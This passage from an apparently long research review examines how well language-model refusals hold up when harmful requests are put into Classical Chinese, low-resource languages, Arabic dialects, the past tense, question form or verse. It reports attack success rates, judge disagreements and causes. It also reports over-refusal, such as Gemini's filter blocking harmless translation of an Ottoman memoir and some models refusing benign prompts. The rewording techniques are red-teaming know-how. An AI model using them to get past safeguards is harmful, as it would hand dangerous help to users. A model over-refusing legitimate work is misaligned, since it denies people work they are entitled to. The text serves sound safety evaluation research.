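On GPT-4o, Huang and colleagues' optimized prompts succeeded 82 percent of the time in English, 86 percent in modern Chinese and 100 percent in Classical Chinese. The English rate was low enough for an improvement to show. If they used the same 50 requests in each language, the nine that failed in English all succeeded in Classical Chinese. By the coin-toss reasoning above, the probability of all nine differences going in the same direction is 2/2⁹, or about 0.4 percent, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

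In Xu's control, optimized English prompts succeeded 100 percent of the time on the same model. The two studies most likely disagree because they optimized their prompts differently. Huang and colleagues developed their method for Classical Chinese and then applied it to English under the same settings, so it may have suited English less well for reasons unrelated to safety training. Xu's English prompts came from a version without cultural or historical content. GPT-4o may also have changed between the two studies. Because English prompts can succeed more than 82 percent of the time, the 18-point gap cannot be used to measure how much safety training in Classical Chinese is missing.

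Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of how much more an old language adds to the success rate of disguised requests than to that of plain ones. For GPT-4o, the difference is (100 − 82) − (2 − 2), or 18 points, using Huang and colleagues' results for disguised requests and Xu's for plain ones. Using only Xu's results, it is (100 − 100) − (2 − 2), or zero. The first estimate mixes two different methods, and the second relies on disguised requests whose success rate was already 100% and could not rise. Resolving this would require testing prompts that succeed only part of the time in English.

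The number of attempts needed can show differences that the success rate does not. Against GPT-4o, Xu's fully optimized prompts needed an average of 2.56 attempts in Classical Chinese, 3.54 in Shanghainese and 5.14 in Cantonese. Against DeepSeek-Reasoner, the averages were 2.98 in Shanghainese, 3.18 in Classical Chinese and 5.84 in Cantonese. The variety of Chinese therefore affects how many attempts the prompts need to succeed, although these figures include no comparison with English.

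The separate control does include English, and the differences there were very small. Optimized English needed slightly fewer attempts on average than the additional Chinese register on GPT-4o (1.24 versus 1.36), but slightly more on DeepSeek-Reasoner (1.52 versus 1.40). However, an average cannot fall below one attempt, so this measure was also close to its limit.

### Judges, scoring and the older models

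The success rate of the optimized prompts also depends on how success is defined. Xu had GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 to 5 for how fully it carried out the harmful request. The score was 20 times this rating, an automatic keyword check could add 20 points, and 80 points counted as a success. An answer rated 3 could therefore pass with the keyword bonus.

As a check, Xu had a second judge, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, score a sample of the same answers. The two judges gave these success rates on the 303 answers that both had scored:

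| | GPT-4o as judge | Qwen-Max as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests (151 answers) | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Optimized prompts (152 answers) | 100% | 88.8% |

The two judges agreed on 93.1 percent of the answers, and the large gap between plain and optimized requests appears in both sets of judgments. The 100 percent rate is less certain, because Qwen-Max counted 17 of the 152 answers to optimized requests as failures.

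Without the keyword bonus, the judges differ much more. An answer then needs a rating of at least 4 to succeed. GPT-4o rated only about 5 percent of all 303 answers that high, while Qwen-Max did so for about 45 percent. Even if all of GPT-4o's high ratings went to optimized prompts, only about a tenth of those prompts would count as successes. This rule may be too strict, because a rating of 3 already means detailed help on the scale Xu adopted from Huang and colleagues. Still, most of the successes behind the 100 percent figure only just passed.

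The same is true of optimized English. Its average score on GPT-4o was 80.4 out of 120, barely above the pass mark, partly because testing of each request stopped at the first success. This score probably had no second check, because it comes from the separate control and Xu designed the second judge's sample around the 36 cells. A stricter judge might bring the English result closer to the 82 percent that Huang and colleagues reported.

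The low success rates for plain requests depend less on the scoring. When Xu lowered the pass mark from 80 to 40, the rate across all languages rose only from 2.4 to 6.3 percent, so few plain requests drew even partial help.

Scoring the answers was another source of error. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Huang and colleagues measured a success rate of 90 percent when the judge scored the untranslated answers and 100 percent when they were first translated into English. The judge apparently missed some harmful answers that were not in English. Xu also translated answers before scoring, but used DeepSeek-Chat, which had also produced the prompts and comes from the same company as one of the target models. The other target, GPT-4o, was the main judge of its own answers. Either overlap could bias the scores.

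Xu also notes that AdvBench tends to inflate success rates, because models can appear to comply with its requests without giving much useful help. Xu had not finished a further control, meant to separate the effect of the rewording from that of improving the prompts over repeated attempts. Only one of its six planned parts, Classical Chinese on GPT-4o, was complete. All 33 requests in that part succeeded without any improvement to the prompts. This fits the view that the rewording matters most, but only for that one combination of language and model.

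The choice of models limits both studies. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and neither it nor DeepSeek-Reasoner represents the safety training of the strongest current models. Xu planned to test Claude Sonnet too but had not finished, so the 18 percent figure for Classical Chinese alone on Claude 3.7 Sonnet remains unconfirmed. A plain English baseline on that model would show whether that figure is an exception to the low rates on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

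### Harmless text in Ottoman Turkish

Semantic invariance also requires models to treat harmless requests alike, which neither study measured. *LLMs for Translation* (Tekgürler, 2025) provides the only other direct evidence on a historical variety, and it concerns such requests. Tekgürler asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the Ottoman Turkish memoirs of Osman Agha, whom the Austrians held captive for 11 years and who completed the book in 1724. Ottoman Turkish, the official written language of the Ottoman Empire, borrowed heavily from Arabic and Persian, and present-day Turkish speakers cannot readily understand it, even in the Latin alphabet.

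Tekgürler submitted 755 passages one at a time and resubmitted any that were not translated. After the second try, 174 (23 percent) remained untranslated. Google's safety system had flagged them for harassment, sexual content, hate speech or dangerous content. The memoir describes war, captivity and sexual affairs, but translating it for historians is harmless.

In a German translation of the same book, used for comparison, Gemini left 19 percent of the 1,699 passages untranslated. The reasons for the blocks were broadly similar in the two languages, and the blocks clustered around the same kinds of events in the story. Tekgürler concluded that the book's content caused the blocks, not the scarcity of Ottoman Turkish in the training data.

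The small gap between 23 and 19 percent does not contradict this. The Ottoman text has 1,095 sentences and the German one has 2,101, so an Ottoman sentence covers about twice as much of the story on average. In any language, a longer passage is more likely to contain something a filter will flag.

One blocked sentence does show an effect of wording. Osman Agha describes how his captor beat him and sent him to a blacksmith's workshop, where he was put in shackles. The word for workshop is *kerhâne*, which meant any place of work in Ottoman Turkish but means a brothel in modern Turkish. The safety system flagged the sentence as sexually explicit, among other things, and Tekgürler attributes the error to the word's modern meaning. With the adjustable safety settings turned off, Gemini translated the word correctly as "forge".

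The model had therefore interpreted the old meaning correctly, while the filter around it apparently reacted to the modern one. That filter, rather than the model, produced most of the blocks in this experiment, so they provide little evidence about what Gemini itself learned from safety training. Either way, a historian gets a translation with part of the book missing.

### Older English, Ancient Greek and Classical Arabic

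Searches found no comparable measurements for Old English, Middle English, Ancient Greek or Classical Arabic, though some may exist. The closest Arabic studies mostly cover present-day varieties, so their results can't be used as measurements for Classical Arabic. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) reports unsafe answers to between 0.2 and 4.6 percent of harmful prompts in living dialects, and *SalamahBench* (2026) finds that safety varies considerably between Arabic varieties.

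Data on older English is lacking, and it would be especially useful because English changed gradually. Plain translations of requests into several stages of the language could show whether refusals weaken with distance from modern English, and whether this happens before the model stops understanding them.

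## Old languages compared with living low-resource languages and dialects

Researchers have tested refusals in Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu and dozens of other living languages far more often than in Latin or Sanskrit. These results may not apply to old languages, because refusals may fail there for different reasons. In a low-resource language (one with little text in the training data), a model usually has few safety examples and also understands the text less well than it would in English, whereas in Latin it probably lacks only the safety examples.

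The grid below places several languages by these two measures. The positions are approximate and differ between models.

| | Safety examples in the language or a close relative | Few or no such examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads it well | Modern Standard Arabic, most Arabic dialects; probably Classical Arabic, Classical Chinese and Early Modern English | Latin and Sanskrit, on recent large models |
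| Model reads it less well | Moroccan Arabic, to some degree | Yoruba; Swahili on small models; perhaps Old English |

The coverage account predicts that a model should often carry out harmful requests in the top right cell, while the meaning account predicts that it should refuse them. Both accounts predict failures in the bottom right cell, so a failure in Yoruba cannot decide between them. Latin's position is debatable, because it would move to the left if training to refuse in Italian also covers Latin.

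The attack success rate mixes the two measures. Let *u* be the probability that a model understands a harmful request well enough to give useful help, and *r* the probability that it refuses a request it has understood. The attack success rate is then roughly

*a* = *u*(1 − *r*).

As an invented example, suppose a model refuses 60 percent of the harmful requests it understands, both in Latin and in some low-resource language. If it understands 95 percent of the requests in Latin and 30 percent of those in the other language, the attack success rate is 38 percent in Latin and 12 percent in the other language. The model gives harmful help about three times as often in Latin, even though its refusals are equally weak in both languages. The formula is a simplification, because if refusals follow meaning, *r* itself rises with understanding.

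### How well models read and write old languages

The relevant skill here is reading a modern request written in an old language. Translating Caesar would be a poor test of this, because pretraining text probably includes his works and several English translations, and the model may partly recall them.

Three models carried out nearly all of the requests in Huang and colleagues' optimized Latin, Sanskrit and Classical Chinese prompts, so they must have understood the gist. However, the optimization favours wordings that a model can follow, so the same models might misread more of the plain translations.

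There is much less evidence for the other historical varieties. Gemini 1.5 Pro understood the Ottoman Turkish word for a workshop in its old sense, but that is a single word. An and colleagues found a curve of English periods inside a Qwen model, but the model could produce this curve by recognizing old spellings without understanding the sentences. The grid places Early Modern English and Classical Arabic in the top row because they are close to modern forms that models read well. Old English, which is not close to such a form, is in the bottom row.

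Reading and writing a language are separate skills, so a model that reads Latin but writes it poorly can still give harmful help in English. There is little evidence on how well models write old languages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's harmful answers to Huang and colleagues' Classical Chinese prompts show that it could write usable content in some form of Chinese, but not that it wrote good Classical Chinese.

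A small test in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) shows how a model's limited ability to write in a language can distort its safety score. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced copyrighted song lyrics on request in English but not in Yoruba, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Gaikwad dropped the copyright requests from the results, since the lower rate in Yoruba reflected the model's ability rather than its safety training.

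*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measures reading more directly, in living languages, by reporting how often models could recover the goal of a request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2 percent of the goals in English but only 10.0 to 48.4 percent in four lower-resource languages, where the other groups of models recovered 60.1 to 94.7 percent. A language can therefore be in the bottom row of the grid for a small model and in the top row for a large one. Running the same check on harmless Latin and Sanskrit requests would show which row each language belongs in for each model.

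### GPT-4 and translated requests in 2023

The best-known result on living languages comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful AdvBench requests into 12 languages and gave them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They translated the replies back into English and sorted them by hand. The model engaged with fewer than 1 percent of the requests in English and 79 percent in the four low-resource languages together.

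The 79 percent figure counts a request as successful if it worked in any of the four languages, and no single language reached that rate. The table gives the results for those four and several better-resourced languages. Its last column leaves out unclear replies and shows how many of the rest gave harmful help.

| Language | Helped | Refused | Unclear | Helped, among clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
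| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 14% |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 3.7% | 93.9% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% | 1% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1% |

Having four tries accounts for much of the gap between 53 and 79 percent. If success in one language were independent of success in the others, the chance of at least one success would be

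1 − (0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840) = 84%.

The measured 79 percent is slightly lower, as one would expect if some requests are harder than others in every language.

The unclear replies matter for the comparison with Latin because an attack can fail without a refusal. Attacks on GPT-4 succeeded much less often in Hmong than in Zulu, yet the model refused only 4.6 percent of the Hmong requests. Most of its other replies made no sense or merely identified or translated the text, so many of the Hmong attacks failed because GPT-4 understood the language poorly.

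Scots Gaelic comes closest to the top right cell of the grid. Only 11.7 percent of GPT-4's replies were unclear, so it apparently read the language fairly well, yet it helped with 43.1 percent of the requests. This is the best evidence from that period that a model could understand a language and fail to refuse in it. Yong and colleagues explained their results by mismatched generalization, the idea behind the coverage account. But they did not study what caused the unclear replies, and an on-topic reply does not prove that the model recognized the harm. GPT-4 sometimes took the computing term "script" to mean the script of a play. A model could make a similar mistake with a Latin word that a translator had used for something modern.

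### Translated requests on newer models

Plain translation is now much less effective against the leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeats the MultiJail test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, with 81,900 prompts and replies in 10 languages. The gap between low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and high-resource ones had largely closed for frontier models, and was 0.04 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

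*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* tests 47 requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, using machine translations that scored well when translated back into English. Among seven commercial models, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10 percent of the time, at 17.4 percent in Zulu and 13.0 percent in Swahili. The language of a request clearly affected whether the reply was harmful, harmless or irrelevant. With harmless and irrelevant replies grouped together, the effect of language was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.089). Still, every model gave harmful answers least often in English, and a modest effect would be easy to miss with so few requests.

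*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reports less reassuring results from a much broader test of ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Of the requests that a model answered safely in English, the mean share that drew an unsafe answer in another language ranged from 21.9 to 44.4 percent. Latin or Sanskrit could qualify as low-resource, but an average over so many languages doesn't give a rate for either.

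Counting only the requests answered safely in English excludes those that would have succeeded without translation, but it does not account for unsafe answers that occur by chance. If a model gave unsafe answers 20 percent of the time, at random and in every language, then 20 percent of the requests it first answered safely in English would draw an unsafe answer on a second attempt, even in English. A bypass rate should therefore be compared with the rate of unsafe answers from repeating the English requests.

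Broken translations also make bypass rates harder to interpret. The rates were highest in certain language families, and the pattern was similar across models. Migone found that this shared pattern was confounded with translation quality, so the languages that look most dangerous may partly be those the translation system handled worst. A garbled request can hide its purpose from the model or lead to a reply that the judge misreads. The models also differed in which languages affected them most, and bad translations alone are unlikely to explain those differences because they remained after every control.

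The figures are least useful for ranking models. Migone calculated the rates in three ways meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank even though their answers stayed the same.

The gap between Migone's rates and the near-zero difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably has several causes. Most of the 78 languages have received less attention from safety researchers than Swahili or Bengali. The models, translations and methods of calculation also differ. Neither result should be generalized to all low-resource languages.

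Gaikwad's check is small enough to show where the failures arise. It used 75 requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, after excluding the copyright requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in 375 attempts across five other languages, or 9.3 percent:

| Language | Standard requests (50) | Contextual requests (25) | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 of 75 |
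| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 of 75 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 of 75 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 of 75 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 of 75 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 of 75 |

Contextual requests, which come with a passage of background text, drew unsafe answers 19 percent of the time in the five languages, compared with 4 percent for standard requests. A longer text gives a machine translator more chances to lose something, and it may also give the model more material for its answer. The check cannot separate these explanations.

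In Gaikwad's statistical test, the probability of an overall difference this large arising by chance was about 0.1 percent. However, the test treats the 375 attempts as independent, although they repeat the same 75 requests. Testing one language at a time, with the coin-toss reasoning applied earlier to Xu's results, avoids this problem. For Swahili, eight requests had different outcomes from English, all in the same direction. The probability of this happening by chance is 2/2⁸, or 0.8 percent. For Tagalog, five requests differed, again all in the same direction, and the probability is 6 percent. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the differences for most of the languages, but the rates themselves are imprecise.

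The Yoruba figure also depends heavily on the method. Wang and colleagues found 82.9 percent compliance, while Gaikwad found 9 percent unsafe answers on the same model. The two tests used different requests and judges. A muddled attempt to answer may count as compliance but not as unsafe content. Gaikwad's judge was a small classifier, and no Yoruba speaker checked its labels. Ivanova adds that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14 that Wang and colleagues studied, so even an accurate figure might reflect something particular to Yoruba.

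Other recent results vary by model. Neuwinger and colleagues found that translated harmful requests got through 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as English ones in models from the Olmo, Gemma and Apertus families. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), where human annotators made the final judgment on each answer, safeguards in other languages were only slightly weaker than in English, and the gap depended on the type of harm. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues used a statistical model that separates several causes of failure and found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

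Models also differ in how they fail. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two models of similar size. Outside English, Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests, while Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages tested.

### Misunderstanding and refusal

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* provides the clearest evidence on how often harmless replies are refusals rather than failures to understand. In its breakdown, 79.0 percent of replies in Chinese were refusals. In Igbo and Swahili, only 17.9 percent were refusals, while 79.2 percent were deflections or failed answers. The 79.2 percent falls to 62.5 percent if generic answers are treated differently, but failures still far outnumber refusals.

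The four smaller models gave harmful answers 64.3 percent of the time in English and 52.7 percent in the lower-resource languages. A reader might conclude that they were safer in those languages. The researchers then linked each answer to their test of whether the model had understood the request, leaving out requests for copyrighted text:

| Requests in lower-resource languages | Harmful answers in English | Harmful answers in the lower-resource languages |
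|---|---|---|
| Model understood | 67.9% | 71.0% |
| Model did not understand | 63.8% | 53.7% |

The apparent gain in safety came from requests that the models had misread. When they understood a request, translating it made little difference. This is only weak evidence that refusals follow meaning, because the models already gave harmful answers to most of the English requests, so translation could remove few refusals. A stronger test would apply the same method to a model that refuses nearly all the English requests and reads the other language well. Latin would suit that test better than Igbo, since most of the requests would fall in the top row.

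### Arabic varieties

Arabic dialects share a script and much of their vocabulary with Modern Standard Arabic, which safety data often includes. They show what happens when a variety is a short distance from the examples. *ArabicDialectSafety* contains prompts in the standard language and in Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan Arabic, written by people who know each variety. Its researchers gave 500 harmful prompts to seven models and counted these unsafe answers:

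| Model | Unsafe answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8 | 1.6% |
| Fanar v2 (an Arabic model) | 5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 1 | 0.2% |

These rates are probably too low, because the judge, GPT-5.2, tended to label unsafe answers as safe. A human annotator relabelled 242 answers and agreed with the judge on only 77.7 percent of them. The rates are also not directly comparable with those from AdvBench, because many of the prompts concern bullying, harassment and sexual content. Not every request appeared in every dialect, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of changing the dialect.

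The same dataset offers evidence on whether understanding or safety data matters more. The researchers trained a smaller model, MARBERTv2, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. It scored at least 0.95 out of 1 in every variety except Moroccan Arabic, where it scored 0.85, even though the dataset has more Moroccan examples (2,393) than Algerian ones (984). The researchers suggest that this is because Moroccan vocabulary differs more from the other varieties and appears less in pretraining text. If they are right, more safety examples did not make up for weaker understanding.

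However, the Moroccan examples may have been harder. They include harmless prompts about self-harm, harassment and harming others, which a classifier has to tell apart from harmful prompts on the same subjects. The harmless Algerian, Egyptian and Palestinian prompts are all about adult content, so a classifier could do well on those dialects by treating every prompt on any other subject as unsafe.

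*SalamahBench* has a better design for isolating surface form. It puts each of 8,270 harmful prompts into Modern Standard Arabic and into Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic, for a total of 49,620. Its main measure, Dialect Shift, is the change in a model's attack success rate from the standard language to a dialect, averaged over types of harm. A second measure shows whether one type of harm departs from that average:

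deviation = (dialect rate − standard rate for that harm) − Dialect Shift.

If a model's average rate rises by 2 points in Egyptian Arabic, for instance, while its rate for fraud rises by 9, the deviation for fraud is 7 points, which the average alone would not show.

The researchers applied these measures to models including three built for Arabic: Fanar 2, ALLaM 2 and Karnak 1. The models ranked in roughly the same order of safety in every variety. But a model's rate in the standard language did not predict whether its rate would rise or fall in a dialect, or by how much. Some types of harm became worse even where the average showed no problem. A model may therefore not make the same decision in a dialect as in the standard language, even when the dialect shares a script and much of its vocabulary with the safety data.

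Neither dataset includes Classical Arabic. Its grammar and vocabulary are generally closer to Modern Standard Arabic than Moroccan Arabic's are, so models would probably refuse plain requests in Classical Arabic about as often as they refuse requests in the dialects. Researchers could check this by adding a Classical Arabic version of each prompt to a paired test like SalamahBench.

### Agreement across twelve Indian and Nepali languages

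Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, tested ten models on 500 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. Native speakers translated the prompts from English. Reviewers checked 720 of the translations and replaced 28, or about 4 percent, so poor translation is less likely to explain the results than in the studies that used machine translation. The languages did not include Sanskrit, but they did include Hindi, Marathi and Nepali, which share its usual script and many of its words.

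For the same prompt and model, the answers received the same safety label in all 12 languages only 12.8 percent of the time. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri treat this as strong evidence that safety does not carry over between languages, but the measure is so strict that the figure can be this low even if answers usually agree. If each answer independently had an 84 percent chance of receiving a prompt's usual label, all 12 would receive it only about 12 percent of the time (0.84¹² ≈ 0.12).

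Some harmless differences also count as disagreement. The judge, GPT-4o, sorted answers into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous, so a harmless explanation in Hindi and a polite refusal in Tamil would get different labels. Under the guidelines for human annotators, a clear refusal could also be labelled "safe", even though refusals had their own label. About a third of the prompts were harmless or deliberately ambiguous.

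In the same experiment, 63.3 percent of the prompts labelled harmful in English were also labelled harmful in a majority of the languages. A separate consistency score ranged from 58.0 percent for Mistral-7B to 84.8 percent for Grok-3. Models with low consistency were often less safe overall. Of Mistral-7B's answers, 45.5 percent were unsafe, compared with 1.0 percent of Grok-3's. Mistral-7B also refused 61.6 percent of the harmless control prompts in Punjabi. Its refusals in that language followed meaning poorly for both harmful and harmless requests.

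### What a well-read language without safety data might do

Plain requests in Classical Chinese rarely succeeded in Xu's controlled test, and results from living languages suggest that most plain requests in Latin would probably also fail on the leading models. Some models may do worse, as DeepSeek did in Zulu, at 17.4 percent. Small open models are harder to predict. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to about 9 percent of requests in five languages, and better understanding of the language could raise or lower that figure, depending on whether the coverage or the meaning account is right for that model.

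The improvement since 2023 does not show which account is right. Swahili, Bengali and Javanese have been in MultiJail since that year, and Yong and colleagues warned OpenAI about Zulu before they published. Developers may have added safety examples in these languages, which is the remedy that the coverage account implies. They may instead have built models that understand more languages and apply a shared sense of harm to all of them. The seven models' low rates in Xhosa, which was in neither of those tests, slightly favour the second explanation. This evidence is limited because Xhosa is closely related to Zulu and had the poorest machine translations of the four languages in the seven-model study.

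Latin has had less of this attention. Gaikwad describes how developers repair failures after release by using incident reports from users to shape later tests and training. This works best for languages whose speakers can reach the developers, and the main incident databases draw mostly on news in English. Hardly anyone uses a chatbot in Latin for everyday business, so ordinary use would reveal few failures. Judging Latin by a low failure rate in Swahili after years of repairs could therefore make Latin look safer than it is.

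If refusals spread between similar languages, results from Yoruba would overstate the risk from Latin prompts. Latin's descendants include Italian, French and Spanish, and in 2023 GPT-4 already refused more than 99 percent of harmful requests in Italian. Sanskrit is related to Hindi and Marathi. Yoruba has no relative with comparable amounts of text or safety data.

Living languages also differ from old ones in their modern vocabulary. Swahili and Hindi have everyday words for phones, banks and passwords, and many of these resemble the English words. Such words give a model direct clues that a request is harmful, which a Latin translation often lacks.

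Living languages also have communities with their own kinds of harm. The prompts in IndicSafe concern caste, religion and regional politics, and Neuwinger and colleagues found that prompts adapted to local culture exposed failures that translation alone had missed. Such content is part of the danger in a living language and has no modern counterpart in Latin. A Latin request is more likely to be translated from English, so studies that translate a fixed set of English requests are a closer comparison than studies that write new requests for each culture.

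## Effects of past tense, verse and archaic style

A request in Latin or Middle English may read like a question about history, a line of poetry or the words of a person from another century, while the same request in Swahili or Hindi usually reads like a message from someone alive today. Any of these impressions could affect whether a model refuses, even if the language itself had no effect. Most of the experiments below therefore keep the language modern and change the tense, genre or period style.

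### Harmful requests in the past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested ten models on 100 harmful requests from JBB-Behaviors, an English test set that covers ten types of harm. A language model reworded each request as a question about the past, up to 20 times, and the attack counted as a success if the tested model gave harmful help in response to any version. They repeated the experiment with questions about the future. The table gives the attack success rates for eight of the ten models, as judged by GPT-4.

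| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

Future-tense requests got past refusals less often than past-tense ones on every model, but usually still far more often than direct requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the tenses may differ because safety data contains more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or because models treat questions about history as more innocent than questions about plans.

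OpenAI's o1 models write out their reasoning before they answer. In successful attacks, summaries of this reasoning show that the model recognized the request might be harmful but often answered anyway because the question was about history. Its answers tended to be less specific than those of the other models, so o1's high success rates probably overstate how much practical help it gave.

### How 20 attempts raise the figure

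With GPT-4o, rewording requests in the past tense succeeded for 57 percent of them on the first attempt and 88 percent within 20 attempts. The first-attempt figure is the fairer one to compare with the 1 percent for direct requests.

Under the formula applied earlier to Xu's optimized prompts, a rewording that worked 5 percent of the time would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The attempts on GPT-4o were far from independent. If each had a 57 percent chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have succeeded at least once with practically every request, but 12 of the 100 requests failed all 20 times, evidently because some were much harder than others.

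Retries also give a judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels 2 percent of safe answers as harmful, about a third of requests that drew only safe answers would still count as successes after 20 attempts. Under a second judge, Llama-3 70B, which was told to look for specific harmful detail, GPT-4o's success rate was 65 percent instead of 88, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 25 percent instead of 53. Neither retries nor a lenient judge is likely to explain the whole rise from 1 to 57 percent on a first attempt.

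### Question form and tense

Rewording the requests in the past tense also changed them from commands to questions. To separate these changes, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, put the same 100 requests into eight grammatical forms, including questions in the present, past and future, and gave every form ten attempts on 16 open models. In every model, at least one form succeeded more often than the command. The largest increase for each model ranged from 15 percentage points in Tulu-3 70B to 71 in Apertus 8B.

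These figures are the worst case because they use the most successful form after ten attempts. In a smaller model, Gemma-2 2B, the largest increase was 60 points with ten attempts but 24 with one. With one attempt, it gave harmful help with none of the commands, 11 of the present-tense questions, 12 of the future-tense questions and 17 of the past-tense questions. Most of the rise therefore came from asking a question instead of giving a command, and using the past tense instead of the present added six requests.

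Klerings and colleagues then looked for the cause inside Gemma-2 2B. They found an internal feature that responds to commands and strengthened it while the model processed harmful requests in the other forms. The model then refused every request it had previously answered, compared with about 18 percent when they strengthened randomly chosen features. It also refused roughly half of the harmless requests on similar subjects that it had answered before. When they weakened the feature in harmful commands, the model gave harmful help only 8 percent of the time. In this model, refusal seems to depend on both the harmfulness of a request and its grammatical form.

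Rewording a request as a question does not weaken refusals in every model. When Zhou and colleagues reworded harmful requests as indirect or hypothetical questions and tried each once, the rate of harmful help fell from 18.9 to 6.8 percent in DeepSeek-V3 and from 14.9 to 7.3 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, though part of the fall may be due to rewordings that lost their harmful intent. In GPT-4o, the rate rose only from 5.4 to 6.2 percent, far below the 57 percent that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured on a first attempt in the past tense. The two studies used different requests and judges, but in GPT-4o the reference to the past appears to matter more than the question form.

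### Past-tense questions on newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI (2025) altered each of 60 harmful questions in about 20 ways, including putting it in the past tense. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of these alterations but were most vulnerable to the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted the past tense better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed much more consistently. Changing only the style, or only translating the question, rarely worked on the Claude models.

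OpenAI describes the past-tense results without giving rates, and its automatic grader made many errors. After checking answers by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading mistakes caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models across all the alterations. The weakness clearly persisted in models newer than those of 2024, but the leading models of late 2026 are several generations newer still and may behave differently.

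Some of the recorded failures are also debatable. OpenAI counts as a failure a Claude Opus 4 answer about how people promoted racism in the past, which lists segregation laws, propaganda and discriminatory lending, much as a history textbook would. Another recorded failure, from o4-mini, describes how people deceived inspectors in the past, with enough practical detail to help someone try it today. Semantic invariance requires a refusal in the second case, but not obviously in the first.

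### Verse and unusual wording

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models refuse harmful requests less often when the requests are in verse. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied why this happens in one open model, Qwen3-14B. The model gave unsafe answers to 10.4 percent of 1,197 harmful requests in prose and 46.9 percent of 1,200 in verse.

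The researchers took 30 pairs of prose and verse requests and added or removed poetic devices, at first one at a time. On average, changing a device altered whether the answer was safe in about 16 percent of cases. No single device was necessary or sufficient. Adding rhyme to the prose requests turned seven of the 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but the researchers attribute this to the changes in vocabulary that came with the rhymes. They conclude that verse works by accumulating unusual features and losing words that the model learned to associate with refusal.

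A simple classifier told verse requests from prose ones with 98.5 percent accuracy using only the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier word as it writes. Length may have contributed to this result, since the verse requests were on average more than three times as long as the prose ones. Within either genre, a similar classifier predicted with only about 66 percent accuracy whether the answer would be safe. Attention is one part of the model's processing, so a clearer safety signal could lie elsewhere.

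*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) offers separate evidence that vocabulary affects refusals. In small open models, changing a single word could lower the refusal rate for both harmless and harmful requests. Harmful content rose only slightly, by at most 0.04 on the judge's scale.

Translation into an old language replaces nearly all of a request's words, so an effect of vocabulary could be mistaken for an effect of the language itself. If models relied mainly on familiar warning words, plain translations should often get past refusals. In Xu's test, plain Classical Chinese did so for only 2 to 8 percent of requests. But Classical Chinese shares its characters with modern Chinese, so some warning words may have survived the translation. Latin and Sanskrit would be a better test.

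*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), by the researchers who studied verse, argues that literary requests probably succeed both because their form is far from the safety data and because the model's goal of interpreting and completing a literary task competes with its goal of refusing harm. The first reason fits the broader version of the coverage account, and the second fits the framing account.

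### The voice of a period

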